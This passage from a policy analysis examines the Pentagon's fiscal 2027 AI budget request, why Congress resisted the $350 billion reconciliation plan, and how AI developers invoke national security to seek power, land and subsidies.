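The infrastructure also depended entirely on the reconciliation bill, while the other AI budget lines probably did not, for the most part. Without that bill, the Pentagon could still pay for much of the software and rent computing power from cloud companies. It would then have something closer to the access Hegseth promised in January.

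### What Congress complained about

Members of Congress objected to the $350 billion reconciliation plan before the Pentagon had published it. Roll Call's *Members split on plan to use reconciliation again to boost defense* (2026) reported in February that the Republican chairs of the two armed services committees wanted $450 billion through reconciliation, to help reach President Trump's goal of a $1.5 trillion defense budget. Republican Senator Shelley Moore Capito assumed that they were trying to "help the president get the number he wants". If Capito was right, the total was set before the list of things to buy.

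Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the Senate's defense appropriations subcommittee, said of the money Congress had provided through reconciliation in 2025, "Before you ask me for another $450 billion ..." In May, appropriators from both chambers pressed Pentagon leaders for more detail on why they wanted so much of the budget through reconciliation, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Offer Skepticism On $350B Defense Reconciliation Plan*.

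Republican appropriators also objected that a reconciliation bill provides money only once, while a factory owner deciding whether to add a production line needs to know that orders will continue. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls starting multiyear missile contracts with one-time money "at best, a contradiction in terms." Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the funds. The committee acknowledged that budget details were arriving somewhat sooner than before but still added reporting requirements.

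The objection to one-time funding also applies to data centers, though less strongly. The Pentagon could buy the buildings once, but it would need electricity and staff every year and new chips every few years. Once the $12.3 billion for operations ran out, later budgets would have to cover those costs.

The House Appropriations Committee called the plan "risky and uncoordinated" when it approved its own defense bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*. That bill provides $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. Although this is 98 percent less than the $54.6 billion requested in total, it is roughly what the Pentagon had asked for in that bill, which covers only discretionary money. The same is true of Golden Dome, a planned missile-defense shield, for which the bill provides about $0.4 billion out of a total request of $17.9 billion.

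According to the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *fy27 defense bill summary*, the House bill also lets Hegseth cut $1 billion from across the department without consulting Congress, based on a "false assumption" of savings from AI tools. Such savings are possible, and Michael has described large ones in report writing, but a cut based on them needs the same evidence as a request for new spending.

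The Senate committee released its bill on November 16. By then the reconciliation plan was in serious trouble, and the committee moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the annual bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary from its Republican majority, lists $3 billion more for the autonomous group and $2 billion more for the task force that defends against drones.

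### How the $350 billion plan failed

Republican support was weak from the start. In June, two senior Republican appropriators came out against another reconciliation bill. Defense Daily's *McConnell: “Safe To Conclude There Will Not Be A Third Reconciliation Bill”* quotes one of them. In July the House passed a blueprint for such a bill with only $60 billion for defense, according to Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA*. Even if Congress had turned the blueprint into law, $60 billion could not have paid for both the AI infrastructure and the drones.

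On August 4, Hegseth and other officials also gave Republican senators a classified briefing, where Michael argued for large AI spending to stay ahead of China. *Pentagon seeks 4th budget reconciliation package on military funds* (Gökmen, 2026) relays Axios' report that one source praised the "level of detail", but the praise concerned weapons stockpiles. Democrats were not invited, though they would have to approve any money that came through the normal process.

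After Democrats won both chambers in November, the White House had only a few weeks left to pass a bill with Republican votes alone. *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package* (Rainey, 2026) reports that Trump called on Republicans to act and Hegseth said $350 billion was the minimum. On November 18, seven months after the request, Senate Majority Leader John Thune said it was still an "open question" whether the bill had the votes. CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass* reports that he wanted Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg to confirm the total and explain to Republican senators why the Pentagon needed it.

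Other problems were probably more important. Santaliz (2026) reported in *Republicans lost hope in Reconciliation 3.0* that many House Republicans did not want to spend their last days in power adding to the national debt. Senator Ron Johnson told NBC News that Democrats opposed the war with Iran and had threatened to shut down the government if Republicans went ahead (repeated in Lynch, *Republicans finally surrender as their last hope flames out*). A newly elected Democrat was also due to take a Republican's Senate seat on December 15, which would leave Republicans with less room for defections.

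On December 5, the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that reconciliation would probably not get defense spending to $1.5 trillion, but he still hoped to reach that figure through "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*. Coons had predicted a final figure closer to $1 trillion, according to Defense Daily's *Coons: Congress ‘Out Of Time’ To Do Reconciliation*. Thune was meanwhile preparing a combined bill to keep the government open after December 11. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) explains that the bill might include the annual defense authorization act, which would authorize $1.14 trillion. Authorization sets policy and spending limits, but the Pentagon can't spend the money without an appropriation.

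### Did vagueness sink the AI request?

Well-specified purchases stalled along with the AI money, so vagueness cannot be the main reason it stalled. The same reconciliation plan gave quantities and prices for the 685 Tomahawks, six landing ships and a hospital ship. Novelly (2026), in *'A terrible risk'*, noted in June that shipbuilding, munitions and Golden Dome all relied on the plan. A separate stopgap funding bill also left out money that the White House wanted for several critical munitions, according to Defense Daily's *Senate's CR Has Ship Construction Exemption, Forgoes White House's Battleship, Munitions Requests*.

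Congress has also funded vague programs. Appropriators writing the fiscal 2026 defense bill complained that "insufficient budgetary information" kept them from assessing Golden Dome's parts, but they still gave the program about $13.4 billion. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Seek Answers on Golden Dome Funds* describes the conditions they attached, including a full spending plan within 60 days and quarterly updates.

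Vagueness may have mattered more in November, when the Senate committee had to choose which parts of the mandatory request to save. The table compares some of the largest items.

| Item | Detail in the published request | Mandatory request | Senate committee moved to the annual bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiyear munitions contracts | Number of missiles for most types | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
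| Golden Dome | Amounts by agency, further details classified | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion | 54% |
| F-35 fighter | 53 aircraft, plus named upgrades | $13.0 billion | $5.7 billion | 44% |
| Drones and counter-drone defense | Five categories, no number of drones | $53.6 billion | $5.0 billion | 9% |

These items add up to $60.7 billion of the nearly $69 billion the committee moved, so little was left for the $46 billion in AI infrastructure.

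Four items are too few to separate the effect of detail from the effects of urgency, cost and politics. The munitions were the best-specified item and did best, while the drones did worst, which suggests that detail may help. But the munitions were also the most urgent item, because the Iran war had used up missiles, and the Pentagon had already negotiated agreements with the manufacturers. Golden Dome did better than the F-35, although less detail about it was public.

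A detailed request can also give a committee reasons to refuse it. The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Cuts Navy Shipbuilding and Battleship Funds* (2026) reports that the Senate committee cut about $18.5 billion from the Navy's shipbuilding request. The committee rejected $1 billion for a new battleship as "early to need" and found that the Pentagon wanted more than $6.2 billion to speed up six vessels that were already well ahead of schedule. It could reach that conclusion because it had a list of ships and a construction timetable. Without similar information about the AI data centers, it could not have known whether the chips would arrive before the software was ready, or whether the Pentagon needed them.

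### When developers ask in the name of national security

AI developers make similar arguments when they want power, land or public money. Compared with the Pentagon's request, their submissions to the White House are usually clearer about how much they want but less clear about the connection with defense.

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its suggestions for what became the AI Action Plan. The company asked for a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and warned that developers might otherwise move their work abroad, where foreign adversaries could access it. A follow-up report that July, *Build AI in America*, moved the target to 2028 and proposed leasing federal land for data centers and speeding up permits. That same month, Trump signed an executive order telling the Pentagon to lease suitable land on military bases for such projects.

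In its March 2025 submission, OpenAI called even the right to train on copyrighted works a matter of national security. In October 2025 it told the White House that the United States should add 100 gigawatts of energy capacity a year, because China had added 429 gigawatts in 2024 and the United States only 51. It also asked the government to extend a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment. The credit would be worth up to $3.5 billion on a $10 billion data center. OpenAI also suggested countering China with grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers.

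These numbers are far larger than any likely military workload would require. The AI Arsenal could buy at most 590,000 chips. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, they would need about 0.9 gigawatts in total, less than 2 percent of the 50 gigawatts Anthropic wanted. Nearly all of the capacity would serve businesses and consumers, or train the next models for them.

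The developers' argument is about national strength in general. A country whose companies train the best models can give its military the best ones, and a model's weights may be easier to steal if the data center is in a country with weak security. Both points are reasonable, but they support almost any amount of construction, because more capacity always gives some further advantage. They also don't explain why taxpayers should pay part of the cost when private investors are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

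Public money is also a problem because the company keeps the profits if the investment succeeds. After an OpenAI executive mentioned a federal "backstop" in November 2025, Sam Altman said the company did not want government guarantees for its data centers. He thought it could make sense for governments to build and own AI infrastructure, as long as they also received the benefits. The Pentagon's plan for government-owned data centers partly fits that description, though it also includes "strategic investment" in facilities that contractors own. The published request does not list the contractors or what the government would get in return.

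Other parts of the Pentagon's budget could finance AI companies. The mandatory request includes $1 billion for a National Security Investment Fund, which may invest in AI hardware among many other things, and $20 billion to support lending by the Office of Strategic Capital. DefenseScoop described the investment fund as part of the AI Arsenal money, but the comptroller's spreadsheet lists it as a separate amount on the same budget line.

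Officials have adopted the companies' broader argument. At the May hearing, Michael said the United States had to stay ahead on "chips, power, innovation and capital formation" to keep its lead over China. Hegseth urged Congress on December 5 to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", according to Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. When the defense secretary asks for money so that companies can build better models, a military requirement is hard to tell from industrial policy. If the request is industrial policy, it may still be worthwhile, but the government would need to compare it with other ways of helping industry rather than with spending on missiles.

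A specific promise would make a developer's claim easier to test. For example, a company with a one-gigawatt data center might agree to reserve 5 percent of its capacity for the government in an emergency, in return for a lease on federal land. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would be about 33,000 chips. Officials could compare the value of those chips with the value of the land, and inspectors could check that the chips were available.

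### The case for flexible or secret requests

The Pentagon has good reasons not to fix every detail in advance. It published this request in April 2026 for a fiscal year that began in October, and some of the chips might not have arrived until 2028, when a model named in the request could have been out of date. The Department of War's *Overview* defends mandatory funding partly on the grounds that it gives more flexibility for technology that is still maturing and more opportunities for new suppliers.

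Demand is also hard to predict. Two years ago, few people would have budgeted for agents that work on their own for hours, and a request based on chatbot use in 2024 would have been much too small. If an army waits until it can measure its needs exactly, commercial customers may have already bought the chips and electricity. Having too little capacity during a war could be worse than wasting money on too much.

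This is a strong argument against listing exact products, but it doesn't justify leaving out the workload. The Pentagon could ask for enough capacity to process a certain number of tokens a day, with low and high estimates, and choose the chips later. It could also explain what it would do with any spare capacity if demand turned out low.

Some lawmakers doubt that the Pentagon needs more flexibility. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Madeline Field, 2026) finds that both chambers worry the Pentagon has not used the flexible powers Congress gave it in recent years. The slow spending of the 2025 money supports this concern, though large construction projects often start slowly.

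Secrecy is easier to justify in some cases. The locations of data centers could help an enemy attack them, and a list of workloads could reveal which intelligence problems the military finds hardest. But Congress already has a way to handle this. In its request for a new air-to-air missile, the Pentagon gives the public a price for each service and puts the details in classified papers. The Pentagon could do the same for AI by publishing broad categories, such as office work, intelligence and model training, and giving the quantities to committee members and staff with clearances. Both parties would need to see the quantities, unlike at the August briefing.

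Congress could also release the money in stages, as it often does for weapons still in development. It might first pay for 20,000 chips, at a cost of about $1 billion before buildings and power, and fund more once those chips were in use most of the day. Heavily used chips may still not be doing useful work, so the Pentagon would also have to show what the work had achieved. Hegseth's January strategy already requires it to collect evidence of both usage and results.
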